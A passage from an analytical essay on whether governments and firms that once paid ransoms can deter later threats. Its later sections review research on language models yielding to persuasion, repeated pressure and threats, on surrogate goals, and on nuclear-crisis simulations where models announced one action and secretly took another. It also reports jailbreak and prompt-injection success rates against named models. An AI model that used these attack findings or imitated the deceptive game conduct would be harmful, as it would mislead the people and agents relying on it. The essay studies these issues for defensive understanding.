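| Lufthansa airliner, October 1977 | The same 11, two prisoners in Turkey and $15 million | Refused and stormed the plane | Pilot murdered, other hostages freed |

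The Stockholm attack came seven weeks after Lorenz's release. The attackers belonged to the Red Army Faction (RAF), a West German left-wing armed group, and demanded the release of prisoners including the RAF's leaders, whom Lorenz's kidnappers had not asked for. The larger demand fits the idea that one success encourages threateners to ask for more.

But the exchange probably didn't cause the attack by itself. According to a cable in the CIA's files (1985), the RAF turned towards freeing its leaders when they were arrested in 1972. *Crisis and Perspectives on Policy Change* reports that an RAF lawyer was already contacting sympathisers in Stockholm in December 1974, two months before the Lorenz kidnapping.

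Schmidt refused to negotiate directly with the attackers and lifted the embassy's extraterritorial status, which left Sweden's government to deal with them. The attackers killed two diplomats, and then an explosion ended the siege. Because the siege lasted less than a day, the RAF couldn't tell how long Schmidt's government would have held out.

One refusal in 1975 had clearly not convinced the RAF that such demands were hopeless, because it tried again in September 1977. It kidnapped Schleyer, the president of the employers' association, and killed his driver and three police officers. According to the CIA's *Terrorism* (1982), the kidnappers demanded that 11 prisoners each receive 100,000 marks and a flight to a country of their choice. In a communiqué the day after the kidnapping, the RAF (1977) named the prisoners and threatened to shoot Schleyer immediately unless the police called off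 their search.

DW reports that by 11 p.m. on the day of the kidnapping, the chancellery had agreed not to release any prisoners. In *To the limits of the constitutional state*, Kraushaar (2017) attributes Schmidt's firmness to the 1975 Lorenz case. All five prisoners freed in that case committed further crimes, including murder.

The government kept its decision secret, even from Schleyer's family. Schmidt told Bärnthaler and Herwig that prisoner exchanges had ended at Stockholm, and that naturally nobody had wanted to tell the family. The police still hoped to find Schleyer, and his kidnappers had more reason to keep him alive while they thought an exchange was possible. A target that has decided to refuse may therefore do better to hide its decision from the current threatener, but a hidden decision can't deter future threateners.

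On 13 October, Palestinian hijackers working in support of the RAF seized a Lufthansa airliner with 87 people on board. Schmidt had refused to free prisoners for one man, but this didn't prove he would refuse when many more lives were at stake. The hijackers shot the pilot. On 18 October, German commandos stormed the plane in Mogadishu and killed three of the hijackers. When they heard the news, the RAF leaders Andreas Baader, Gudrun Ensslin and Jan-Carl Raspe killed themselves in prison. The police found Schleyer's body the next day.

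Refusing had become easier since 1975. Dahlke counts at least seven crisis teams that met in parallel during the Lorenz kidnapping that year. The foreign ministry's team had no television, although the kidnappers were communicating through the media. Within weeks, the state interior ministers agreed to let the federal police office collect intelligence for the whole country. Later that year, the public broadcasters signed an agreement on how to cover such crises.

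In 1977 the government could impose a news blackout and send commandos. The opposition's leaders sat on the crisis committee and shared responsibility for refusing, as they had for the exchange in 1975. Schmidt and his wife had also put on record that they did not want to be exchanged if anyone kidnapped them. Kraushaar points out that some of these measures stretched the law. The constitution did not provide for the crisis committees, and a hurriedly passed law cut imprisoned RAF members off from their lawyers.

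### What the kidnappers did next

Schmidt believed that the refusals of 1977 had changed how the terrorists thought. In the 2013 interview, he said that German terrorists had never tried to take hostages again and had only committed murders. This isn't quite right, because in November 1977 members of the 2 June Movement kidnapped the Austrian manufacturer Walter Palmers in Vienna for ransom. But his family paid, not a government, and German left-wing groups do seem to have given up taking hostages to free prisoners.

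The RAF's own account supports this. *The Guerilla, the Resistance, and the Anti-Imperialist Front* (1982) describes the group's struggle up to 1977 as centred on whether its prisoners would go free. It calls that year's campaign "our most serious defeat" and proposes a new strategy, in which underground members would coordinate their attacks with militants living openly. This is rare evidence of a threatener abandoning a demand after repeated refusals. However, the group doesn't attribute the change to a belief that the government would always refuse, and it was writing to win over supporters after a failure.

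Several other things had changed by then. With Baader, Ensslin and Raspe dead, a successful kidnapping would have gained the RAF less, although most of the other prisoners on its list had survived the crisis. The rescue in Mogadishu had shown that hostage-takers might die without achieving anything. Courts had sentenced five of the men who kidnapped Lorenz to between 10 and 15 years in prison. By 1982, according to the CIA, some West German officials thought only 16 to 20 RAF members willing to commit assassinations were still at large. In the small model's terms, the chance of refusal had risen, success had become less valuable and attempts had become more dangerous. Any of these changes could have deterred some kidnappings.

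The refusals also did not end the violence. The RAF tried to kill an American general in 1981 and later murdered other prominent figures, including the banker Alfred Herrhausen. In the interview, Schleyer's son told Schmidt that refusing in 1977 had not prevented further attacks, and Schmidt agreed. A no-concession policy can remove the reason to take hostages, but it doesn't protect people from a group that wants to kill them.

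West Germany's new reputation for refusing terrorists' demands may not have extended to other kinds of threat. Dahlke calls the Lorenz case the last terrorist attack in which the government gave in. But Briggs reports the view that al-Qaeda's North African branch gained greatly from ransoms paid by Germany, France and Spain. West Germany's refusal to free RAF prisoners in 1977 gave kidnappers in the Sahara little reason to expect Germany to refuse a ransom decades later.

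### American promises and the arms sales to Iran

The United States has tried to stop conceding more than once. *'No Concessions'?* (Gilbert, 2019) reports that pirates kidnapped another 700 Americans in the 20 years after Congress paid Algiers in the 1790s. The United States eventually went to war with one of the pirate states, but Jenkins notes that it paid ransom again as part of the settlement.

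When kidnappers began seizing American diplomats in 1969, the US government held the host country responsible for getting them back. Brazil, Guatemala, the Dominican Republic, Haiti and Mexico all freed prisoners with tacit US approval. RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014) describes how attitudes hardened as the kidnappings increased.

The change was gradual and had begun before Nixon's statement made it public in 1973. In 1970, Uruguayan guerrillas demanded the release of 150 prisoners in exchange for Dan Mitrione, an American official. Uruguay refused, and Washington considered paying a ransom disguised as a reward for information, but the guerrillas killed Mitrione after ten days. The following year, kidnappers in Turkey demanded $400,000 for four American airmen. Washington supported Turkey's refusal, and the kidnappers freed the airmen and fled when they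 feared they were about to be surrounded.

Jenkins suspects that the statement had no deterrent effect, because other governments went on making concessions to free Americans. His data include 78 kidnappings of Americans in the 1970s and 66 in the 1980s. These totals don't show whether he is right, since the 1970s include years before and after the statement, and the main location of the kidnappings shifted from Latin America to Lebanon.

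The Reagan administration then secretly broke the policy by selling Iran weapons in return for Iran using its influence to free Americans held in Lebanon by groups it backed. Individual hostages came home as the weapons arrived, including Father Martin Jenco, a Catholic aid official held for 18 months. But kidnappers took more people in the meantime, which Jenkins compares to keeping a "bank account" of hostages to trade. Trading weapons for hostages one at a time gave the kidnappers a reason to replace each one they released.

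The sales became public in late 1986, and the scandal presumably made it much riskier for officials to approve another deal. It is harder to tell whether the kidnappers now expected refusal. In January 1987 kidnappers in Beirut seized Terry Waite, a Church of England envoy who was trying to free the other hostages. The surviving hostages didn't come home until 1991, after Lebanon's civil war had ended. Their captors also wanted Kuwait to release imprisoned comrades, and holding Americans protected them from American retaliation, so they might have kept the hostages even if they had been certain no more weapons would arrive.

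A later case suggests the breach did not permanently ruin the policy's credibility. Islamic State demanded several million euros for each of its European hostages but more than $100 million for the American journalists James Foley and Steven Sotloff. Gilbert suggests the group may have deliberately set the American demands impossibly high, because killing the hostages would attract attention and recruits. If so, the group expected the United States to refuse and took advantage of that. But the high demands might also have reflected hostility to the United States or a belief that Americans were worth more.

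By then the policy covered much less than Nixon's words had implied. The United States exchanges prisoners with states and armed enemies, and it lets others pay ransoms. Gilbert notes that it also allows ransoms to captors who are not on its official list of foreign terrorist organisations. These exceptions make the policy easier to keep, and in Milgrom and Roberts's model they needn't damage a reputation if everyone expects them.

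### When complying stops working

American policy on airline hijackings changed much faster. Jenkins writes that before September 2001, nobody contemplated rejecting hijackers' demands. Hijackers usually wanted to change the plane's destination, and the standard response was to comply and deal with them after the passengers were safe. Once hijackers had flown airliners into buildings, the government had to consider shooting down a hijacked plane with its passengers on board.

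Decades of compliance probably did little to make this new attitude less believable, because anyone could see that complying might no longer save the passengers. Hijackers only had to believe that the government now had more to lose by giving in, not that it had become more resolute. This fits Press's argument that opponents judge a country more by its current power and interests than by its record. It is unclear how much the new attitude deterred hijackers, because airlines reinforced cockpit doors and airports tightened screening in the same period.

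### New leaders in France

Before France tried to change its policy, the number of French citizens abducted abroad rose from 11 in 2004 to 59 in 2008, according to foreign ministry figures that Gilbert takes from a book by Joel Simon, the director of the Committee to Protect Journalists. Simon links the rise to French ransom payments, though the figures alone can't show this. Sarkozy took a harder line after 2010 but applied it inconsistently, and many hostages died.

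François Hollande replaced Sarkozy as president in 2012, and in 2013 the French government said it would stop paying ransoms. A new leader with a new policy might have persuaded kidnappers that France had changed, but the ransoms it reportedly paid to Islamic State in 2014, which Briggs mentions, made the new policy less credible.

A new president also inherits the public pressure that led earlier governments to pay. A former French hostage told Simon that some of the kidnappers had proposed releasing him and a colleague after deciding that they were journalists, not spies. Others saw the mass protests in France, concluded that the two were too valuable to release for nothing and kept raising the ransom. Replacing the leader may not help much if voters would push any successor to pay.

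### Laws against paying

Italy and Colombia tried to stop families from paying. A 1991 Italian law provided for freezing the assets of a kidnap victim's family. Colombia outlawed ransoms for a time, and Jenkins mentions a British kidnap negotiator who spent months in a Colombian jail for helping to arrange one.

Jenkins sees little apparent effect from either country's ban. Briggs argues that such bans do harm, because families lose the state's support and fewer of them report kidnappings. Underreporting also makes the official figures hard to interpret. Suppose kidnappers take 100 people a year and families report 90 of the cases. After a ban, kidnappings fall to 90, but families report only half of them. The official count drops from 90 to 45, so the ban appears to have halved kidnappings when it reduced them by only a tenth.

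A freeze works only if the authorities know about the kidnapping. Kidnappers can get around it by telling the family not to call the police, and a family that wants to pay also has a reason not to call. The law may therefore fail when families are most determined to pay.

Public bodies are easier to restrict because auditors can inspect their accounts. Some governments have used such restrictions to fight ransomware, in which attackers lock or steal an organisation's data and demand money. In 2021 North Carolina barred its state agencies and local governments from paying attackers or communicating with them. Florida passed a similar ban on payments in 2022. In July 2025 the British government announced plans to ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure.

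Such a law could help a city that has paid before, because attackers don't have to believe that its officials have become more willing to refuse. But attackers who break into any poorly protected network may not know who owns it until they are inside, let alone which laws apply. Even if attacks on public bodies fell, the attackers might have moved on to private companies, as Argentina's guerrillas did when the government refused their demands.

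### Companies that face repeated demands

Companies targeted by Argentina's guerrillas had difficulty escaping. Guerrillas held a Coca-Cola executive for ransom and soon kidnapped two more. Foreign companies withdrew their expatriate staff, but the kidnappers switched to local employees, for whom the companies felt just as responsible. Kidnapping was too lucrative to abandon. According to Jenkins, guerrillas in neighbouring Uruguay needed about 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, while those in Argentina could get that much or more from one kidnapping. The kidnappings continued until the military regime destroyed the guerrilla groups in a campaign that also targeted the rest of the opposition.

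Ransomware attackers can also keep a copy of a company's data after it pays. After police seized the systems of the ransomware group LockBit in February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency said the systems held data from victims who had paid. PowerSchool, an American supplier of school software, paid a ransom after a data theft in December 2024. In May 2025, extortionists used data from the same theft to threaten individual school districts.

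These second demands depend on more than the payer's reputation, because a data thief can threaten to publish the same files again, whereas a kidnapper who releases a hostage has to take another one before making a new threat. An organisation that decides to stop paying therefore has to be ready to refuse demands over data it has already paid to protect. Cases like PowerSchool's show that extortion can continue after a payment. To show that paying makes further extortion more likely, researchers would need to compare payers with similar organisations that refused, including those that never disclosed an attack.

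### Which changes were followed by fewer threats

| Main means of change | Case | Later threats | Other explanations and complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated refusal | West Germany, 1975–1977 | Hostage-taking to free prisoners apparently ended | RAF leaders' deaths, arrests and rescue forces |
| Public statement | United States, 1973 | Kidnappings continued | Other governments still made concessions |
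| Exposure of a secret breach | United States, 1986 | Captors kept hostages until 1991 | End of Lebanon's civil war |
| New leader and statement | France, 2013 | Hostage-taking continued | France reportedly still paid |
| Law against paying | Italy and Colombia | Little apparent effect | Families reported fewer cases |

The clearest change in threateners' behaviour followed West Germany's refusals. The three main hostage-takings by German left-wing groups in the table came within 31 months, so it is very unlikely to be a coincidence that two decades then passed without another attempt to free prisoners this way. Threateners can therefore abandon a demand even when the leaders who once granted it are still in office. But the government's refusals, the suicides, the rescue and the arrests all came close together, and no similar country went through only some of these events, so it is hard to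 tell how much the refusals contributed.

Governments also tend to change policy after an unusually bad period, which can make any new policy look effective. Suppose a country averages four kidnappings a year, but has eight in one year by chance and announces that it will stop paying. Even if the announcement has no effect, the best guess for the next year is four, so the policy will seem to have halved kidnappings. Conversely, if a war is making kidnapping more common, a policy that prevents some kidnappings may still appear to fail.

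Failed reversals are also more likely to become known than successful ones. A hostage's death or a leaked payment attracts attention, while a company that paid once, refused the next demand and heard nothing more has little reason to tell anyone. Successful reversals may therefore be more common than the known cases suggest. But some governments that appear to have stopped paying may just have learned to hide their payments.

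## How language models respond to threats and repeated pressure

Researchers can repeat a conversation with a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, hundreds of times and change only one thing, such as whether the model has already given in. Historians can't rerun the autumn of 1977 to see what West Germany's refusals would have achieved without the Mogadishu rescue. Most of these experiments with language models have involved users who argue or insist, and few have involved threats, so the kind of pressure matters when interpreting the results.

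### Threats and other kinds of pressure

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its bills, and a criminal wants the agent to send $10,000. The criminal could try four approaches.

| Approach | What moves the agent | Would a rule against conceding to threats stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion: argue that a disputed bill is fair | A reason that it accepts | No |
| Deception: send a forged invoice | A false belief | No |
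| Threat: promise to publish customer data unless it pays | The harm it expects from refusing | Yes, if the agent follows the rule |
| Wearing down: repeat the request until it pays | Repetition alone | Only if the request carries a threat |

The first three rows follow definitions in *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Wearing down would probably count as a kind of persuasion under those definitions, but it deserves its own row because the agent changes its answer without getting any new argument, information or penalty.

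Smith and colleagues found that when an AI reviewer rejected another agent's proposal after a threat, it named the coercion 80% of the time and said 77% of the time that the threat had no bearing on its assessment. These percentages cover only rejections, so they don't show how often threats succeeded.

An observer who learns only that an agent paid can't tell whether it was threatened, deceived, persuaded or worn down. If an agent pays a forged invoice, forgers have reason to target it again, but the payment is only weak evidence of how it would respond to extortion. The experiments below mostly test whether models give in to persuasion or repeated pressure, and a model that does badly in them might still refuse threats.

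### Whether one concession leads to another

People who have committed themselves to something are more likely to agree to later requests that are consistent with it. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this and other classic principles of persuasion on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, using requests it was supposed to refuse. Across 28,000 conversations, the principles together raised compliance from about a third to just over 70%.

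The follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reasoned before answering. When a model had already granted a milder request in the same conversation, its compliance with the objectionable one rose from just under half to more than four-fifths, one of the largest effects in the study. All the persuasion principles together raised compliance from about 35% to 51%.

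In the chain-store models, a concession matters because it reveals the target's type. Here, the experimenters decided which conversations would include an earlier request, and the same three models took part in conversations with and without one. The conversations with an earlier request therefore didn't involve more yielding models, so something about the earlier exchange must have changed what the models did next. A threatener who saw the first concession would be right to expect a second, even if it already knew exactly how the model usually behaves.

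The concession may not account for the whole effect. In the published example, the comparison conversation contained no earlier request. The earlier exchange therefore also gave the model a related answer to build on, and may have made the next request look like part of an ordinary discussion. To isolate the effect of conceding, researchers would need a comparison conversation with an equally relevant exchange in which the model granted nothing. Meincke and colleagues also chose requests that the models sometimes granted and sometimes refused, so the rates don't describe how models treat objectionable requests in general.

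The newer models seem harder to sway. The overall rise was 16 percentage points, compared with nearly 40 in the first study. But some of that improvement may come from the first study using a smaller model that didn't reason before answering, and an easier request, to insult the user. Meincke told the online magazine Knowledge at Wharton that it would be surprising if the problem ever disappeared completely.

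### Yielding when a user keeps pushing

Repeated pressure can look more effective than it is, because models also change some answers when nobody contradicts them. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) examines sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy. In its tests, models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when a user only asked whether they were sure, and 15% to 34% when the user asserted something false.

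A model that hasn't finished training can change its answers much more often even without pressure. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tested this by writing an answer on the model's behalf, adding an irrelevant remark from the user and asking again. At the end of its first training stage, OLMo-3 7B abandoned the planted answer with an average probability of 46%. Anyone measuring a model's concession rate therefore has to subtract the changes it would have made anyway. If a model changes 10% of its answers after a neutral remark and 30% after a contradiction, the contradiction accounts for about 20 percentage points.

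In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight recent models 200 questions with reasoning switched off. After the first answer, a scripted user pushed a wrong answer or a particular opinion three times. The table shows how often the model agreed at the end, excluding conversations in which it agreed from the start.

| What the user pushed | Model agreed at the end |
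|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a factual question | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to an easy logic puzzle | 6.4% |
| An exact figure for something nobody can know | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy question | 13.1% |
| A wrong answer to a hard logic puzzle | 29.7% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

The user's wording made little difference. Plain repetition won agreement in 15.0% of conversations, and fallacies and emotional appeals won it slightly less often. Agreement depended more on whether the model could check the claim. Models gave in 35.5% of the time on hard puzzles they couldn't solve, compared with 3.5% on those they could. When Yang and colleagues let two of the models reason at maximum effort, agreement on hard puzzles fell to zero, from 19.2% for one model and 12.5% for the other.

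Most of this yielding happened because the models didn't know the answer and followed a confident user, whereas a government that pays a ransom usually understands what it is giving up. More reasoning fixes the models' problem, but it might not help against threats. Like the causal decision theorist with the blackmail letter, a model could reason that it should concede when a fixed rule would have prevented the concession.

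Some models took their concessions back. They agreed with the user at some point in 16.5% of conversations but at the end in only 13.2%, so in about a fifth of the conversations with a concession, the model no longer agreed by the end. A model loses nothing by changing an answer back, so these reversals differ from a ransom payment, which a company can't take back.

The timing of a model's concessions helps show whether repeated pressure wore it down or it simply granted the request. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) tested sixty models in several scenes. In one about a doctor's note, 94% of concessions came in the first reply, before the user had applied repeated pressure. In another, where the user wanted encouragement for a bad plan, every concession came at the third or fourth turn. A test that stopped after one message would have missed all the concessions in the second scene, and one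 that reported only the final result would not have distinguished the two scenes.

### Recovering after a concession

For a target that has already conceded, what happens next matters more than how easily it gave in. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, looked for facts that a model could state correctly under two different wordings. They then had a user insist on a false answer for up to four turns, and saved the conversation at the moment the model accepted it. From that point they started several separate continuations to see whether the model would return to the truth. These are results for four of the eight small models that they ran on their own computers:

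| Model | Accepted the false answer | Later correct in the same conversation | Correct in a fresh conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.8% | 8.0% | 89.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 92.5% | 100% | 87.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 89.7% | 54.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 55.4% | 89.9% | 95.0% |

The first two models gave in almost equally often, but one nearly always stayed wrong afterward, while the other always recovered. How often each model gave in therefore didn't predict whether it would recover.

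The final questions in the two right-hand columns were worded differently, so Dutta and colleagues ran a stricter comparison with the same wording throughout. Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases when given the whole conversation, and in 42 when the history contained only the original question and a neutral reply. In an earlier run, it answered correctly in only 23 of 46 cases when the history kept its original correct answer but nothing after it, so the concession can't explain the whole difference. That score may be low because the final question included an instruction to disregard earlier claims, which the model may have applied to its own correct answer.

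Most models didn't need a fresh conversation to recover from accepting a false answer. After Dutta and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, only Llama 3.2 3B still showed a significant difference between continuing the same conversation and starting a fresh one. Six larger models accepted 87 false answers in total, then gave 79 correct answers in the same conversation and 75 in a fresh one. Models that failed to recover didn't always keep conceding. In 126 continuations with the full history, the smaller models answered correctly 68 times, repeated the false answer 20 times, and hedged or declined to answer 36 times.

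Starting a new conversation removes the concession from the model's context but leaves the model itself unchanged. This restored most of Llama 3.2 3B's earlier behaviour, though it doesn't settle what an attacker can infer from one conversation about the next. A government that has paid a ransom can't erase its memory of the payment this way, and the kidnappers would remember it anyway.

### Surrogate goals

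Training or instructions can also make an AI agent respond to threats in a particular way. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues describe Bob, who has handed some business decisions to an AI agent. Alice wants Bob to leave the local market and threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising about his business unless he does. Bob responds by making the agent care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost her the same and be just as likely to succeed. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

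Preventing the burning is a surrogate goal, which an owner gives an agent to draw threats away from what the owner really cares about. Suppose the agent gives in to 40% of threats and Alice always carries out the rest. Without the surrogate goal, Bob loses the market 40% of the time and suffers the advertisements 60% of the time. If Alice threatens to burn money instead, Bob still loses the market 40% of the time but never suffers the advertisements. The surrogate goal makes failed threats harmless to Bob and leaves Alice no worse off, but it doesn't aim to make threats rarer, as a no-concession policy does.

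For this to work, the agent has to treat both threats alike. If it gave in less often when Alice threatened to burn money, she would go back to threatening Bob's business. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could do this in 101 scenarios, which they generated with GPT-4 and then filtered and corrected by hand. Each contained an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. They ran every scenario 20 times to estimate how often a model gave in, and compared four methods:

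- A plain prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught the model to answer threats to burn money as it would answer ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure asked the model to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat and respond to the translation, with each step in a separate context.
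- A variant of the three-step procedure used a model fine-tuned for the translation.

Fine-tuning produced the closest match between responses to the two kinds of threat, the three-step procedure came a close second, and the plain prompt did much worse. The plain prompt leaves the model with the information that burning Alice's money won't hurt Bob, which may make it less likely to give in. The prompt's discussion of surrogate goals may also lead the model to answer in the style of a game theory text. In the three-step procedure, the model that responds is given only an ordinary threat, so its responses must match those to ordinary threats if the first two steps work perfectly. Fine-tuning avoids the problem by training the model directly on the responses it should give.

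The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 points, and the plain prompt by more than 10 when models answered without reasoning first. But the three-step procedure failed with GPT-3.5, which refused to translate so many threats that only 55 scenarios produced usable results.

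The experiment tested whether models respond to two kinds of threat in the same way, not whether they follow a policy of refusal. Its concession rates don't show how models treat threats by default, because Oesterheld and colleagues changed the prompt to get more varied behaviour. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in, and a model that always refuses trivially treats both kinds of threat the same. The prompt also had to tell models not to give in to pointless threats, because even strong models often did so as readily as with real ones. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, if a few lines of instructions can change how an agent responds to threats, a threatener who can't see those instructions has little idea what type of agent it is facing.

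A surrogate goal also has to be credible. Alice must trust that the agent cares as much about burned money as about the advertisements. A past concession gives her a reason to doubt this, because she has seen an ordinary threat succeed but may never have seen a threat to burn money succeed. Even if she believes the agent, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the agent could give her one by also becoming slightly less likely to give in to ordinary threats, though they didn't test this.

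That would bring back a small version of the original problem, since the agent would have to convince Alice that it now resists threats it used to accept. But it wouldn't have to change her beliefs as much. If she already believes that both threats succeed 40% of the time, lowering her estimate for the ordinary one to 39% is enough to make her switch. To deter her entirely with a no-concession policy, the agent would have to convince her that it would refuse often enough to make every threat unprofitable.

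### Models judging a rival's record

A language model might also have to decide whether to believe a target. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises lasting 329 turns in total. Each turn, each model assessed its rival's credibility and predicted the rival's next move. It then announced its intended action and privately chose an action, which could be different. Both sides saw the announcements and actions afterwards, so each built up a record of keeping or breaking its word.

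| Model | Actions that matched its announcements | Rivals rated it highly credible | Rivals rated it not credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 52% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 51% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 21% | 21% |

The ratings followed the models' conduct, although three models are too few to measure the relationship well. The models' written reasoning also suggests a link. Claude, for example, concluded that GPT-5.2's "credibility is shattered" because it had twice threatened to move towards nuclear weapons and then held back.

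GPT-5.2 gained little from its high ratings, because its rivals trusted it to show restraint. In games without a deadline, it usually announced mild actions and took them, and its opponents escalated without expecting a strong response. It lost all four of these games against other models. When a deadline meant that continued restraint would lead to certain defeat, it behaved quite differently and won six games out of eight. In one, it showed restraint for most of 18 turns and launched a nuclear attack on the 19th. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced.

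GPT-5.2's rivals kept relying on its record after its situation had changed. An AI system deciding whether to threaten a government that used to concede might also rely on that government's record, and discover the new policy only when the government refused. The comparison is loose because GPT-5.2 had shown restraint without conceding anything, and it kept its change of approach secret, whereas a government with a new policy wants everyone to know about it.

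Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. The most accommodating action they took was to return all forces to their original positions, which made up about 7% of actions. Payne suggests that training may make it hard for models to learn to capitulate, or that models may treat any concession as disastrous for their reputation.

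The instructions are a simpler explanation for at least some of this behaviour. In one scenario, the model read that its allies would desert it if it backed down. In another, it read that backing down would set off challenges around the world. These warnings gave the models good reason not to concede, so the result is weak evidence of how they would act without them. The result also means that the games contain no target that gave in and later tried to refuse.

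Threats rarely worked in the games either. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time, and only when the threatener had already shown that it would follow through. If models judge promises to refuse in the same way, they will give less weight to a target's announcement than to a refusal they have seen. But 21 games are too few to establish this firmly, and developers have since released stronger models.

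The simulations can't show how long a past retreat would affect how a model judges its rival, because Payne decided what the models would remember. Each turn, a model saw a list of its rival's announcements and actions over the previous five turns. Only a nuclear escalation far beyond what the rival had announced stayed in view longer, and it lost about 15% of its weight each turn, leaving roughly a fifth after ten turns. A concession would have dropped off the list after five turns, as it does in theoretical models of short memory, where a firm can clear its record with a run of good conduct. A developer could just as easily build a system that kept every concession on file permanently.

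## What an AI system's past concessions tell an attacker

A past concession helps an attacker only if it is evidence about whatever will respond to the next threat. With a government, there is little doubt who that will be, but an AI system's record can belong to several things at once. Suppose a company's AI agent paid an extortionist $10,000 in March, the model's developer updated the model in June, and a second attacker hears about the payment in July. The payment could reflect something about that one conversation, the model that took part in it, every product with the same name, or how the developer trains its models.

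Most of the figures below concern prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. Others concern jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Both usually work by deception, so the figures don't measure how often models give in to extortion. But they help show how much an attacker can learn from a record of attempts, and how much of that still applies after an update.

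### What the record belongs to

| Record of | What carries over to a fresh conversation | What carries over after retraining or a new release | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conversation | Only what the system has stored | Only what the system has stored | The attacker and whoever keeps the logs |
| A set of weights | All of it | An uncertain part, because old and new models often share training data | Anyone who can send the model requests |
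| A model name | All of it, if the same weights and filters are in place | Possibly very little, even if the name stays the same | The public |
| A developer | All of it | Its habits of training and testing | The public, through test results and news reports |

A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds. As long as they stay the same, a concession in one conversation is evidence of how the model would respond in all the others. Starting a new conversation may remove the effect of the earlier concession, but the attacker still has a copy of the threat that worked.

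An AI system's name is a poor guide to its weights. Anthropic, for example, offers one Claude model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos. An attack might therefore fail against Fable but succeed against Mythos, even though their training was identical.

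Several models can also answer under one name. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on pre-release tests, describes filters that send some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer. The security firm Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against this arrangement, with 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Nearly 57% of the attempts succeeded, all of them among the roughly 64% that Opus 4.8 answered. None of the 2,826 attempts that Fable 5.1 answered succeeded.

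Fable 5.1 conceded to none of the requests it handled itself, but filters passed two-thirds of all requests to an earlier model, Opus 4.8, which conceded to nearly nine in ten of them. Anyone who recorded these results under the name Fable 5.1 would therefore learn mostly about Opus 4.8. The comparison may be a little unfair to Opus 4.8, because the filters could have sent it the requests most likely to succeed.

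Changing the safeguards around a model can make its past concessions a poor guide to an attacker's odds, even if the model itself stays the same. In earlier tests of a browser agent, Anthropic found that attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 13.8% of the time with no safeguards, 10.7% with the old ones and 2.0% with improved ones.

### Why attackers keep trying

A prompt injection may cost almost nothing to try, whereas a kidnapper has to risk prison to find out whether a government will pay. Suppose each attempt costs $1 and a success is worth $10,000. In the small model of deterrence, b is then 0.9999, so the attacker should keep trying unless refusal is at least 99.99% likely. The efficient kidnappers described earlier would have stopped once refusal was 80% likely. If the system conceded 1% of the time, which would deter almost any kidnapper, each attempt would still bring in $100 on average.

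Attacking an agent takes more than sending a message. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. An extortionist also needs something to threaten the target with. But a bluffer can send the same empty threat to thousands of agents, just as one email with hidden instructions can reach every agent that summarises an inbox.

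Attackers can also share what worked. 0DIN, a security firm that collects jailbreaks, tried the ones it already had on new Claude models and found 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5 on the day of release. The last figure is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access before the testing was complete. Kidnappers share news of ransoms too, but others learn from this only that a government might pay, whereas anybody who copies a working jailbreak may get the same result.

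If a developer has published a model's weights, attackers can practise threats on their own computers, where nobody else sees the results. They might learn exactly when the model concedes even though its public record shows no concessions.

The model may have no memory of the March payment. If it also hasn't been trained or instructed to consider future attackers, it has no reason to refuse a threat just to repair its reputation, as a government that has conceded might. Its concession rate is then a fairly direct measure of its disposition to concede.

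The developer has a reputation to protect and can quickly change the model's disposition. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of the OpenAI model that rarely refused one set of hazardous biology requests when its external filters were off. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated configurations on November 6. An updated variant later refused every request in the set.

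### How many refusals show that an update worked

Suppose an attacker knows that the old version of an agent conceded to 5% of attempts. The developer has released an update that either cut the rate to 0.1% or left it unchanged, and the attacker thinks the two are equally likely. The attacker then makes sixty attempts, and the agent refuses them all.

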